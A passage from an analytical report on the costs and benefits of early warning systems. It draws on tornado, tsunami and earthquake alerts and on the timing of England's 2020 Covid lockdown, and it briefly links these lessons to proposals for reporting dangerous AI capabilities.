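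False alarms therefore probably reduce the response to tornado warnings, but the effect is likely nearer the lower end of Simmons and Sutter's range, or below it. Response can also weaken in other settings. Public alerts prevented as many as 45 percent of casualties in the first months of the war in Ukraine but became less effective over time, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023).

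### The cost of sheltering

For a tornado, C in the formula is mostly lost time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. Those warnings covered whole counties, although a tornado damages only a small part of one. In October 2007 the Weather Service began drawing warning areas around the storm, a change estimated to reduce the area under warning by 70 to 75 percent.

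Many people ignore warnings, so the time people actually spent sheltering fell by less, about 66 million person-hours a year, worth $750 million. Forecasters could achieve this saving just by being more specific about who was in danger, without getting better at predicting whether a tornado would form.

Ugarov compares the cost of sheltering under the newer system with the lives it saves. He values each life at about $11 million and, in his simpler calculation, an hour of sheltering at $9.80. Warnings save about 19 lives a year and reduce the cost of deaths and injuries by $252 million, but people lose time worth $112–157 million, about half of that benefit.

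### Giving the probability

A yes-or-no warning applies a single threshold to everyone, but people differ in how much effort sheltering takes and how much it protects them. Someone watching television in a basement can shelter with almost no effort. A mobile-home resident has to drive somewhere, which takes more time and effort but also greatly reduces the risk of death. If forecasters state the probability of a tornado, each person can decide whether it is high enough to justify acting.

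Ugarov estimated what this would be worth by asking people how they would respond to different probabilities, then calculating how often forecasters would issue each probability with the information they have today.

| | No warnings | Yes-or-no warnings | Warnings with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 69 | 50 | 42 |
| Cost of deaths and injuries | $872 million | $620 million | $535 million |
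| Cost of time spent sheltering | $0 | $112–157 million | $58–165 million |
| Net yearly benefit | $0 | $96–140 million | $172–279 million |

Giving probabilities almost doubles the net benefit. About seven more people survive each year because some people act at probabilities too low to trigger a warning today. A current warning implies roughly a 35 percent chance of a tornado within ten miles, but 60 percent of postal survey respondents would take some action at 20 percent. The higher estimate of the benefit also assumes that people differ in how much they lose by sheltering. Those who lose the most would shelter only when the risk was high, which would cut the total cost of lost time by about half.

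These figures depend on what people say they would do in an imagined emergency. Ugarov also assumes that people who first look for more information will still shelter before the tornado arrives. If some wait too long, giving people probabilities will save fewer lives than he estimates. But he also cites an experiment suggesting that probabilities reduce the loss of trust after false alarms. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of a tornado has already told people that none will come four times out of five.

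The Weather Service already has a special category, the "tornado emergency," for confirmed tornadoes that could cause catastrophic damage. Wolff and colleagues found that only three of the 89 emergencies declared between 2014 and 2023 were false alarms, all from the same storm. But the emergencies covered only 23 percent of tornadoes in the top three strength categories, which cause about three-quarters of all tornado deaths. Ugarov recommends adding forecasts for probabilities as low as 5 or 10 percent, because about half of the people he surveyed would take some precaution at 10 percent.

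## Tsunamis: evacuating for waves that may not come

A tsunami is a series of long waves that usually follows an undersea earthquake. Evacuating a coast before one arrives can shut down a city for half a day, whereas sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour. Destructive tsunamis are also rare at any one place, so many evacuations will be for waves that do little harm. The cost of responding to alerts (k × C in the formula) can therefore be large, and much of it depends on what officials tell people to do.

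### From earthquake to flood forecast

A tsunami crosses the deep ocean at about 220 metres per second, nearly as fast as an airliner. Vibrations from the earthquake that causes it travel through the ground at 3 to 10 kilometres per second, so distant instruments detect them long before the wave arrives. Jin and Lin describe in *Managing tsunamis through early warning systems* how the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, which NOAA runs in Hawaii, uses this time. Its automated system can detect an earthquake in three minutes and locate it in four. Scientists on call then need a few more minutes to estimate its size and compare it with past earthquakes in the region.

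An earthquake's size is a poor predictor of the size of the wave. Only about 0.1 percent of an earthquake's energy goes into the tsunami, according to *Evolution of tsunami warning systems and products* (Bernard and Titov, 2015), and many strong earthquakes produce no dangerous wave. When forecasters had only seismometers and coastal tide gauges, 75 percent of their alarms were false, meaning people evacuated and no flood came.

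NOAA developed the DART buoy to measure the wave itself. A pressure sensor on the seabed can detect a wave half an inch high, according to NOAA's leaflet *Tsunamis*, and a surface buoy relays the reading by satellite. Forecasters look for the simulated tsunami that best fits the readings, then run the simulation forward to predict how high the water will rise at each harbour. In 2011 they forecast the flooding at Kahului, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, six hours before a tsunami arrived from Japan.

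The buoys cannot help until the wave reaches one of them. Forecasters therefore issue a first alert based on the earthquake and revise it as readings come in. For the whole process to save anyone, Jin and Lin note, it has to fit within the time the wave takes to arrive:

**detection + assessment + evacuation < travel time**

Honolulu's police have estimated that evacuating Waikiki, the city's main beach district, takes two and a half hours. There is enough time for that when a wave comes from Japan, Alaska or Chile, but a tsunami that starts within 400 kilometres of the coast arrives in less than about 30 minutes. *Tsunami Warning and Preparedness* (National Research Council, 2011) advises people that close to the source to treat shaking ground or a retreating sea as their warning.

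Japan's experience suggests how much evacuating can help. A tsunami killed 22,000 people on the Sanriku coast in 1896, after an earthquake that people barely felt. In 1933 the ground shook violently, many residents ran to high ground, and about 3,000 people died. The two waves were not identical, so the difference in deaths is only a rough guide to the value of evacuating. *USVI Tsunami Walks* (Browne and Martinez, 2025) describes practice evacuations on foot in the US Virgin Islands in which every group reached safety within 15 minutes.

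### The Indian Ocean in 2004

On 26 December 2004 a tsunami that began off Sumatra killed more than 235,000 people around the Indian Ocean. Many of them were in places the wave took hours to reach. It arrived in northern Sumatra in about 30 minutes, Thailand in an hour and a half to two hours, and Sri Lanka in two to three hours, according to the US Geological Survey.

An alarm sounded at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center eight minutes after the earthquake struck, and staff issued a bulletin seven minutes later, according to a NOAA timeline reprinted by LIRNEasia (2005), an Asian policy institute. The Center served the Pacific, and it used the bulletin to tell Pacific countries that their coasts faced no threat, as NOAA (2004) explained three days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded* reports that within an hour NOAA also alerted members of the Pacific system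 to a possible tsunami near the epicentre. The members included Indonesia and Australia, but not India, Sri Lanka or the Maldives. The director of the National Weather Service said his staff had no contacts for those three countries in their address book.

If someone had passed on a warning at the 15-minute mark, people in Sri Lanka would have had at least an hour and three-quarters to leave the beach. They got no usable warning, so they had no lead time. The coordinator that IAPS proposes for reports of dangerous AI capabilities is meant to prevent a similar failure to pass on warnings.

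Better communication would not have saved everyone, because the wave reached northern Sumatra too soon for a distant centre to do much. *Warning for the 26 December 2004 tsunamis* also argues that, given the knowledge and procedures of the time, nobody could reasonably have expected an effective warning. Even if this is right, only the staff on duty can be excused, because governments could have agreed on contacts, sirens and evacuation routes years earlier.

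When another large earthquake struck off Sumatra in March 2005, the Center issued its bulletin after 16 minutes, about as long as it had taken in December 2004. LIRNEasia published an argument that a separate Asian warning centre would therefore save no lives, since it could not detect earthquakes any faster. The argument is sound about detection, but the largest failure in 2004 came after the earthquake had been detected.

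Warnings reached some people in East Africa, where the wave arrived last. The Mail & Guardian reported that officials in Mombasa, Kenya, cleared more than 10,000 holidaymakers from public beaches. Weiss and Bahlburg surveyed the Kenyan coast two months later and attributed the light damage partly to effective warnings and partly to protective reefs. In neighbouring Somalia, the tsunami killed at least 176 people, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Somali tsunami death toll climbs* (2005). Because reefs also protected Kenya, the warnings cannot be credited with the whole difference between the two countries. Forced Migration Review also found that even in Kenya and Tanzania, the news did not reach those who died.

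### What the buoys are worth

The case for the buoys began with a false alarm in 1986, when a tsunami warning led Hawaii to evacuate Waikiki and send all state employees home. Traffic jams trapped cars inside the evacuation zone. The waves arrived on time but flooded nothing, and the state put the cost at about $40 million. NOAA started its buoy research the following year.

In November 2003, after an earthquake in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, scientists used readings from two buoys to predict a wave of only 0.3 metres in Hawaii. Officials did not order an evacuation, partly because of that forecast. NOAA's leaflet estimates that this saved $68 million. US prices rose by about two-thirds between 1986 and 2003, so the figure looks like the 1986 estimate adjusted for inflation. The leaflet's estimate also assumes that officials would have ordered an evacuation without the buoys. A NOAA web page,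 also titled *Tsunamis*, says better forecasts had prevented at least three evacuations by 2011 and saved $200 million, again about $67 million each.

Jin and Lin estimate that one buoy costs $82,000 to $159,000 a year, including installation. At the higher figure, the 39 buoys in NOAA's leaflet would cost about $6 million a year, so avoiding one evacuation every 11 years would cover that cost. Emergency repairs at sea could raise it considerably.

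Jin and Lin also estimated the value of a warning system for the islands of the South Pacific, which have about 8 million people and a combined yearly output of $20 billion. They multiplied the yearly chance of a damaging tsunami by the losses that warnings would prevent, as a share of output.

| Who pays and benefits | Damaging tsunamis | Losses averted, as share of output | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost |
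|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 1 in 100 years | 45% | $90 million | $0.25 million (3 buoys) |
| Whole region | 1 in 500 years | 7% | $2.8 million | $0.80 million (5 buoys) |
| Independent countries only | 1 in 1,000 years | 1% | $0.1 million | $0.80 million (5 buoys) |

NOAA's web page lists the first two results as the benefits of its buoys, so the published range of $2.8 million to $90 million a year comes from this same estimate and doesn't independently support it. The page also describes the 7 and 45 percent as shares of damage avoided, but Jin and Lin meant shares of economic output.

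Those percentages are the weakest part of the model. They come from the total losses of Sri Lanka and the Maldives in 2004. Using them assumes that a warning would have prevented all of those losses, but hotels and roads cannot be moved out of a wave's path. If warnings averted only a quarter of such losses, the benefit in the middle row would fall to $0.7 million a year, less than the cost.

The model also leaves out the cost of evacuations and of warning the public, but it counts deaths only as lost economic output. If each prevented death is valued at $10 million, a system that saved one life every ten years would be worth $1 million a year, more than the higher cost of the buoys.

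On rich coasts, evacuating can cost more than the property damage from the tsunami. NOAA's web page cites a study of a hypothetical tsunami reaching California from Alaska, which put the cost of evacuating at $2.8 billion and the property damage at $0.9 billion. Evacuating people does not protect buildings, so at $10 million per life, it would have to prevent about 280 deaths to be worthwhile.

### Honolulu, 29 July 2025

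At 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time on 29 July 2025, an earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center put Hawaii under a tsunami watch about nine minutes later, according to *PTWC Response as a US TWC* by the Center's director, McCreery. The first estimate of the earthquake's size was uncertain. Staff initially put the magnitude at 8.0 and later raised it to 8.8, which means about 16 times as much energy, according to the messages the Center sent that day (Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, 2025).

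The wave reached the first buoy after 26 minutes and lifted it almost 3 feet, the second-largest reading in the network's history, according to the NOAA tsunami modeller Vasily Titov (2025). At 2:43 p.m. the Center issued a formal warning, about four and a half hours before the first wave was due. The city ordered people out of the standard evacuation zone four minutes later.

The largest wave recorded by any Hawaiian gauge reached 1.74 metres above normal sea level, at Kahului. At Honolulu the water rose 0.33 metres. Flooding was minor, and nobody died in the evacuation, but traffic stood still across much of Oahu, the island that includes Honolulu. *Hawaiʻi Tsunami Panic* (Angarone, 2026) reports that the city's review found 92 percent of that traffic unnecessary, based on preliminary findings by the state's transportation department.

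The Honolulu Department of Emergency Management's *Tsunami Warning* (2025) concludes that "the response worked," and Angarone reports that the roads in the main evacuation zone had largely cleared by the time the first wave was due. The absence of deaths is weaker evidence that the evacuation succeeded than it seems, because the waves that reached Honolulu would probably have killed few people anyway. Titov credits the forecast with helping to prevent deaths around the Pacific, but he also says that forecasters "did get a bit lucky" because the tsunami's main force missed populated areas.

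### A false alarm and a correct decision

The warning was a false alarm in the ordinary sense for Honolulu, where a rise of 0.33 metres did not justify emptying the waterfront. It was more accurate for Kahului, where the wave fell within the range of 1 to 3 metres that the National Weather Service's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) forecast for some Hawaiian coasts.

Whether officials were right to evacuate depends on what they knew at 2:43 p.m., not on what happened at 7:17. Suppose the evacuation cost as much as the one in 1986, about $120 million at today's prices, and that a large wave would have killed 1,000 people who stayed. Preventing those deaths would be worth $10 billion, so r is about 83 and evacuating makes sense if the chance of such a wave is above 1.2 percent. After one of the largest earthquakes on record and a near-record buoy reading, officials could not safely assume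 the chance was lower.

A bad decision can likewise turn out well. In 2004 thousands of people on the island of Réunion ignored warnings and rushed to the shore to watch the sea, according to the Mail & Guardian. The waves there damaged boats and ports, but a larger wave could have drowned the spectators.

If clearing Waikiki takes two and a half hours, Honolulu could have waited until about 4:45 p.m. to start evacuating and used the extra two hours to collect more buoy readings. As the readings came in, forecasters did conclude that the overall impact on populated areas would be smaller than they had first feared. But starting that late would have left no margin for traffic jams or for moving people who could not leave on their own. By 4:11 p.m., requests to evacuate bedridden patients had already overwhelmed the city's 911 system.

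### The cost of a vague instruction

The decision to evacuate the danger zone was sound, but many people outside it also left. The meteorologist Businger (2025), in the news site Honolulu Civil Beat, blames state officials for turning a detailed forecast into a blanket alarm. He says the Center had identified harbours facing north and west as the most likely to suffer. McCreery's presentation does include separate forecasts for Kahului and Hilo. But the warning was already vague when it reached state officials, because the Center's own messages to Hawaii's emergency managers stated that "all shores are at risk" and that wave heights "cannot be predicted".

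Forecasters have good reason to be cautious about wave heights. In 2011 Japan's weather agency at first underestimated the earthquake and therefore the tsunami. People responded without urgency, and many never received the corrected forecast. But officials can tell people whether they live in the evacuation zone without knowing the exact wave height.

The city's first evacuation message gave fairly good local guidance. In *Lesson Learning from Past Tsunami*, Walter (2025), the deputy director of the city's emergency department, says it linked to a map, advised people near the shore that they could go up in a tall building, and told those outside the evacuation zone to stay off the roads. Then statewide phone alerts and hourly sirens reached people in both safe and dangerous places. Walter says the statewide messages reduced the reach of the local guidance. Many residents also confused the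 standard evacuation zone with a larger one meant for extreme tsunamis.

At 3:30 p.m. the city and state authorised their workers to leave early, which put more cars on the road. But under a standing Honolulu Police Department directive, employees outside the evacuation zone are supposed to stay where they are to avoid gridlock.

The long notice made this worse. One man who lived on the 31st floor, well above any wave, went out to collect his father and spent an hour driving a few blocks, AP reported. Others left safe areas to buy petrol and groceries. The state's transportation director said he did not regret warning people early, but that "everybody tried to fill" the extra time. He thought people could have driven home in 20 minutes instead of two and a half hours if they had stayed put until the roads cleared.

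Unnecessary trips reduce the value of a warning. They raise C, because people lose time and businesses close for no benefit, and they can lower s(T), because the traffic delays people who are in danger. If clearer instructions had halved the assumed $120 million cost without putting anyone at greater risk, r would have doubled to about 167, even with the same forecast.

The same habits would be far more dangerous if the earthquake were close to Hawaii. Walter told Hawaii Public Radio that Honolulu would then have less than 30 minutes before the wave arrived, too little time for people to look up their zone and sit in traffic. The city has since launched an online tool that shows the hazards at each address, and its review recommends that officials publish only the map of the zone they are evacuating.

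## Earthquakes: where to set the alert threshold

An earthquake warning system detects an earthquake that has already begun and alerts people farther away, usually only seconds before strong shaking reaches them. Nobody has time to check an alert before it goes out, so designers must choose the alert threshold in advance and let software apply it. Seismologists have simulated millions of earthquakes to work out how that choice affects misses, false alarms and costs.

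### From rupture to alert

An earthquake starts at one point on a fault and grows as the break, or rupture, spreads. It sends out fast, usually weak P waves, followed by S waves that travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second and normally cause the strong shaking. Seismometers near the fault detect the first waves and send their readings to a processing centre far faster than the waves travel. Software there estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, predicts how strongly each place will shake, and alerts phones, trains and factories wherever the expected shaking exceeds the threshold. Japan's national system works this way, and so does ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs on the West Coast.

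Close to an earthquake's source, the shaking arrives before any alert can. In Israel this "blind zone" extends about 25 kilometres, according to Israel Hayom's *Military adds earthquakes to public alerts system* (2022). If an earthquake struck near the northern Dead Sea, Jerusalem would get four or five seconds' notice and Tel Aviv would get 21 seconds.

Warning time also depends on how long the earthquake takes to grow. A magnitude 5 rupture lasts about one second and a magnitude 6.7 rupture about eight, but both begin the same way. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a system can recognise an earthquake's size halfway through the rupture at the earliest. The paper measures shaking as a percentage of g, the acceleration of a falling object, where 2%g is light shaking and 20%g is very strong.

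To warn someone 100 kilometres away of light shaking, the system has to recognise a magnitude 6.7 earthquake, which takes about four seconds. The S waves need almost 29 seconds to travel that far, which leaves about 25 seconds' notice. To warn someone 65 kilometres away of shaking at 10%g, the system has to recognise a magnitude 8 earthquake, which takes about 18 seconds, and the S waves arrive less than a second later.

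### What waiting costs San Francisco

Minson and colleagues apply this reasoning to a magnitude 8 earthquake on the San Andreas fault that begins off the northern California coast and ruptures south towards San Francisco. This is close to the best case for a warning system, because the rupture takes more than a minute to approach the city.

| Alert when expected shaking in San Francisco reaches | Time since rupture began | Magnitude so far | Notice |
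|---|---|---|---|
| 2%g (light) | 20 seconds | 7.0 | 48 seconds |
| 5%g | 38 seconds | 7.4 | 33 seconds |
| 10%g | 54 seconds | 7.6 | 19 seconds |
| 20%g (very strong) | 67 seconds | 7.7 | 8 seconds |

Waiting until very strong shaking is likely therefore uses up 40 of the 48 seconds. These warning times are upper limits, because they assume a system with no delays. If the equipment takes two seconds to process and send an alert and a person takes three to get under a desk, that person needs at least five seconds of notice to take cover in time.

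But the 48-second alert goes out when the system has detected only a magnitude 7 earthquake far from San Francisco. Most such ruptures stop before reaching magnitude 8, and shaking in the city is then light at most. People who want the longer notice have to accept alerts for many earthquakes that do them no harm.

Replays of real earthquakes also show the benefit of alerting early. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* ran the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through warning software. With thresholds set at weak or light shaking, people in some places with strong to severe shaking would have had 20 to 30 seconds of warning. The software initially estimated the magnitude 7.8 earthquake at only about 7, but this error matters less when the threshold is low.

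### Why a perfect system still makes mistakes

In a second paper, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (2019), Minson, Baltay and colleagues imagine a system that knows the full extent of every rupture the moment it begins. It would still make mistakes, because earthquakes of the same magnitude at the same distance can produce very different shaking, with a standard deviation of about a factor of two. If the system expects 10%g at a building, the actual shaking will be between 5%g and 20%g about two-thirds of the time, and above 20%g about one time in six.

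The researchers simulated 10 million earthquakes spread randomly across California and drew the actual shaking for each from this range. They also simulated 480,000 years of earthquakes for four Californian cities and got similar results.

Suppose damage begins at 20%g and people are alerted whenever the system predicts at least that much shaking. This is the same as alerting them when the probability of damage is 50 percent or more. In the random simulation, this policy catches only 28 percent of damaging earthquakes.

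The alert system misses so many cases of strong shaking because small earthquakes greatly outnumber large ones. With each step down in magnitude, earthquakes become about ten times as common, but the expected shaking only halves. Suppose that at some distance a magnitude 7 earthquake should produce 20%g. For each of those, there will be about ten magnitude 6 earthquakes, which should produce 10%g. One or two of the ten will reach 20%g anyway, and the system will not have sent an alert. A lower threshold would catch them, but it would also trigger alerts for the other eight or nine.

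### The cost-reduction formula

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what the action costs. Suppose that each damaging earthquake costs someone L, and that with an alert they can prevent this loss by spending C. Over many earthquakes they receive N₁ correct alerts and N₂ false alarms, and there are N₃ misses. Their costs are:

- **Without alerts:** L × (N₁ + N₃)
- **With alerts:** C × (N₁ + N₂) + L × N₃

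The alerts therefore save L × N₁ − C × (N₁ + N₂). Minson and colleagues divide this saving by the cost without alerts and call the result the cost reduction, CR. If f is the number of false alarms per correct alert (N₂/N₁), m the number of misses per correct alert (N₃/N₁) and r the loss-to-cost ratio (L/C), then dividing top and bottom by L × N₁ gives

**CR = [1 − (f + 1)/r] / (m + 1)**

Alerts catch 1/(m + 1) of damaging earthquakes. A person must act f + 1 times for each correct alert, so alerts save money only if r is larger than f + 1. For someone who always responds, CR is the yearly value V from the earlier formula as a share of the preventable loss.

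Minson and colleagues describe a printing firm whose presses jam in strong shaking, causing $1,000 of damage. If warned, the firm can stop the presses, losing $200 of production, so r is 5. Even with no misses and no false alarms, the firm loses $200 in each earthquake, so warnings can save it at most 80 percent of the $1,000.

### Cheap actions and expensive ones

With the threshold at 50 percent, the system catches 28 percent of damaging earthquakes and misses 72 percent, so m is 72/28, or 2.57. Of the alerts, 31 percent are false, so f is 31/69, or 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent catches 73 percent of damaging earthquakes, but 70 percent of alerts are then false. That makes m 0.37 and f 2.33, so for a user with an r of 100

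CR = (1 − 3.33/100) / 1.37 = 71 percent.

The same calculation gives the other values for damage at 20%g:

| Alert when the probability of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | CR if r = 100 | CR if r = 5 | CR if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% | −116% |

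An r of 100 might describe a person who gets under a desk for a few seconds to avoid a falling bookcase. For them, low thresholds are far better, even though most of the alerts are false. The printing firm gains only slightly from lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 percent, and at 5 percent it loses nearly all the benefit.

When r is 2, the 10 percent threshold does net harm. Suppose an action costs $1,000 and prevents a loss of $2,000. Without alerts, 100 damaging earthquakes would cost the user $200,000. With alerts, the user spends $243,000 responding to 73 correct alerts and about 170 false alarms, and loses another $54,000 in the 27 earthquakes the system misses. The total is $297,000, which is 49 percent more than without alerts.

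The 10 percent threshold is better than the 50 percent threshold only when r is above about 4.5. This fits the rule of acting when the probability exceeds 1/r. Under that rule, the best threshold is 50 percent for an r of 2, 20 percent for an r of 5 and 1 percent for an r of 100. As with tornado warnings, no single threshold suits everyone. A train operator can slow its trains and speed up again a minute later, but an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million. Systems like ShakeAlert can let users set their own thresholds.

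*Quantifying the Value of Real-time Geodetic Constraints for Earthquake Early Warning* (2019) reached a similar result using data from past earthquakes. For users with an r of 10, alerts based on seismometers alone were worth having when the threshold was set at weak shaking, but not when it was set at moderate shaking. Adding measurements of how far the ground had moved, which better reveal the size of very large earthquakes, made alerts worth having at every threshold tested. Better data can reduce misses without the extra false alarms that a lower threshold brings.

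The CR model leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. It assumes that every correct alert arrives in time, but lower thresholds produce earlier alerts, so the model probably understates the advantage of low thresholds. It also assumes that people keep responding however many false alarms they receive. Minson and colleagues suggest that false alarms might even serve as drills, but the tornado studies give some reason to doubt that.

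Earthquake alerts may be rare enough to limit the problem. According to *Earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms but it's still worth it* (Lin, 2019), a typical place in California feels an earthquake about twice a decade. A system with an excellent chance of warning people about both earthquakes would produce about four false alarms in the same period. By comparison, the southeastern counties that Lim and colleagues studied each had about 11 false tornado warnings in five years.

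### Does a public system pay for itself?

California's experience suggests that false alarms take up little of the public's time. Three earthquakes shook the Los Angeles area in August and September 2024 but did little or no damage. They set off more than 12 million phone alerts, according to the *2025 CA Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2025) from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. If each alert had led someone to spend half a minute under a desk, the total would have been about 100,000 hours. At the $9.80 an hour that Ugarov used for tornado sheltering, that time is worth about $1 million, or a tenth of the value of a statistical life.

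The system itself costs much more. *The Cost-Effectiveness of a Public Californian Earthquake Early Warning System* (Gobbato, Shome and Woo, 2017) puts the price of a West Coast system at $38 million to install and $16.1 million a year to run, or about $520 million over 30 years. The three researchers worked for RMS, which models catastrophes for insurers, and used its casualty model to estimate how many lives alerts would save.

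They assumed that alerts would save nobody in a building that collapsed. For everyone else, the benefit grew with distance from the epicentre, because more notice would let more people reach shelter without falling. Eight seconds is enough to find a safe place in the same room, and 15 seconds to reach the next room. In a repeat of the large 1857 earthquake in southern California, alerts might save about 100 people. In a repeat of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, which struck at 5:12 a.m., they might save only about 20, partly because the city would be in the blind zone.

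After accounting for how likely each earthquake is, Gobbato and colleagues expect alerts to save more than 50 lives in California over 30 years. At $10 million per life, that is worth $500 million. They add $40 million for fires, based on a 10 percent chance of an earthquake in which alerts would prevent 1 percent of about 1,600 fires, each costing $25 million on average.

On these figures, the benefits exceed the costs by only about $20 million. The true margin could be larger, because the costs include Oregon and Washington while the benefits do not, and because the $500 million in benefits counts only the 50 lives saved, not the several hundred serious injuries that alerts should also prevent. But the estimate of lives saved may be too high. Earthquakes killed just over 200 people in California in the previous 60 years, or about 100 per 30 years, and Gobbato and colleagues think alerts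 would probably have prevented fewer than half of those deaths. The system would save more than 50 lives only if the next 30 years were deadlier than average.

The state has since commissioned a new assessment. *California Earthquake Early Warning System (CEEWS) Benefit-Cost Assessment* (Rabinovici, 2025) estimates that a phone alert is worth $574 to each person who gets at least ten seconds' notice of strong shaking, counting only the physical injuries and post-traumatic stress it prevents. At that value, the system would have to give about 28,000 people such an alert in an average year for the benefits to cover its $16.1 million running cost.

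Rabinovici also reports that Californians' willingness to pay for the system implies benefits at least 20 times its cost. That figure may include the value of reassurance as well as of prevented injuries. Cal OES was still reviewing the full assessment in August 2026, according to its *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026).

Alerts could save more lives where buildings are weaker. *Evaluating the Impact of Earthquake Early Warning Systems on Casualty Reduction* (Orihuela and Clinton, 2025) gives a preliminary estimate that mature systems would cut earthquake deaths in Central America by about 10 percent. It also finds that the benefit would be considerably larger if people on the ground floor ran outside instead of taking cover. In California, experts advise against running outside because falling debris has killed people who did.

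### Injuries caused by alerts

People can also get hurt while responding to a false alarm. Researchers in Israel estimated how often this happens from the country's records of people injured while responding to missile alerts. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* used these records to compare alerting quickly, which produces more false alarms, with waiting for a more certain estimate, which leaves people less time to protect themselves. The cost of injuries was much lower with quick alerts.

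Nof, Yagoda-Biran and Zwebner (2023), in *Truaa Earthquake Early Warning System for Israel*, roughly estimate the difference. They applied the errors that Israel's system made in its first two years to the earthquakes of 2010–2020, then used the missile records to estimate how many people the unnecessary alerts would have injured. This harm was about a tenth of the potential harm from shorter notice. However, people may respond differently to missile and earthquake alerts. If running to a bomb shelter causes more falls than getting under a table, the missile records overstate the harm from false earthquake alerts.

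Israel's first public earthquake alert was false. On 26 October 2024 the army blew up a tunnel in southern Lebanon with 370 tons of explosives. About four seconds later, the system estimated a magnitude of 5.25, above its threshold of 4.5, and it alerted more than a million people. Schardong, Kurzon and colleagues report in *Earthquake Early Warning alert in Israel due to a 370 T explosion* that the system's final estimates were much closer to the true value of about 3.6. Waiting for a better estimate might have prevented the false alarm, but a five-second delay would leave Jerusalem with no warning of an earthquake near the northern Dead Sea.

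Better safeguards can prevent some false alarms without raising the alert threshold. In December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. USGS's *Updates ShakeAlert false alert M5.9 earthquake near Carson City, NV* (2026) traces the error to false readings from five seismometers, three of which had faulty communications. The agency is changing how the software handles such readings while trying not to slow alerts.

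The false alert in Israel does not seem to have made people less willing to respond. In *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards, some of whom had received the alert. Most still intended to follow earthquake alerts, although they were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. In *Public preferences and expectations from an earthquake early warning alert*, the same researchers report that people preferred quick alerts to more certain ones, as they had in surveys in 2022 and 2023. But respondents described their intentions after a single false earthquake alert, so the survey cannot show how they would act after several.

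## Epidemics: what acting a week earlier is worth

Unlike an earthquake, an epidemic does more damage while officials decide how to respond, because everyone who catches the disease can pass it on. Epidemics therefore provide the best evidence on the value of warning measured in weeks.

### Doubling times

Early in an epidemic almost nobody is immune, so new cases grow exponentially, rising by about the same percentage every day. In England in March 2020, confirmed cases of Covid-19 at first rose by about 21 percent a day. At that rate, 100 new cases on one day become 121 the next day and 380 a week later. The doubling time, D, is about 3.6 days.

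Suppose a government imposes restrictions on a day with x new cases, and cases then fall by a steady percentage each day. There were x / 1.21 new cases the day before, x / 1.21² the day before that, and so on, so the total up to that day is a fixed multiple of x. The total afterwards is also a fixed multiple of x. If the government had acted T days earlier, x would have been smaller by a factor of 2^(T/D), and so would the whole epidemic. The share of cases averted is therefore

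**s(T) = 1 − 2^(−T/D)**

When cases double every 3.6 days, each week of earlier action divides the total by about 3.8. Acting one week earlier prevents 74 percent of cases, two weeks 93 percent and three weeks 98 percent. The first week prevents the most cases because each further week removes the same share of a smaller number.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Dropkin (2020), in *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0*, used early deaths to estimate a doubling time of 2.7 days. The government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) put it at three to four days by the start of the lockdown, according to official findings quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025). For doubling times between 2.7 and four days, acting a week earlier would avert 70 to 83 percent of cases.

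The rule describes harm that is already spreading, so it would fit an epidemic that someone started with an AI system's help better than it would fit the growth of AI capabilities.

### England's first wave

England's government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March 2020 and announced a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) simulated the spread of the virus in each of England's seven health service regions. They fitted their model to records of deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, then changed the lockdown date and reran it.

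| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The earlier lockdown would have prevented 23,000 deaths, with an uncertainty interval of about 10,000 to 33,000. Another week's delay would have added 84,000. The second figure is much larger because the epidemic was growing, and each week of delay caused more deaths than the one before.

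An extra week of lockdown was worth much less once cases were falling. Knock and colleagues estimate that extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented 8,300 deaths by December, about a third as many as starting it one week earlier.

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used a much simpler method. They measured how fast confirmed cases, mostly among hospital patients, were growing. Cases rose by 21 percent a day until 20–23 March, then by about 6 percent a day until 3–7 April, and then fell by about 4 percent a day. They attributed the first change to the voluntary measures and the second to the lockdown. They then moved both changes one or two weeks earlier and simulated each version 100,000 times.

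Acting one week earlier would have cut total cases up to 1 June from about 158,000 to 41,000, or by 74 percent. Acting two weeks earlier would have cut them to 10,500, or by 93 percent. The two-week result is not separate evidence, because each week of earlier action leaves about 26 percent of cases, and 26 percent of 26 percent is about 7 percent. Both results follow from a growth rate of 21 percent a day and the assumption that the same measures would have worked equally well earlier.

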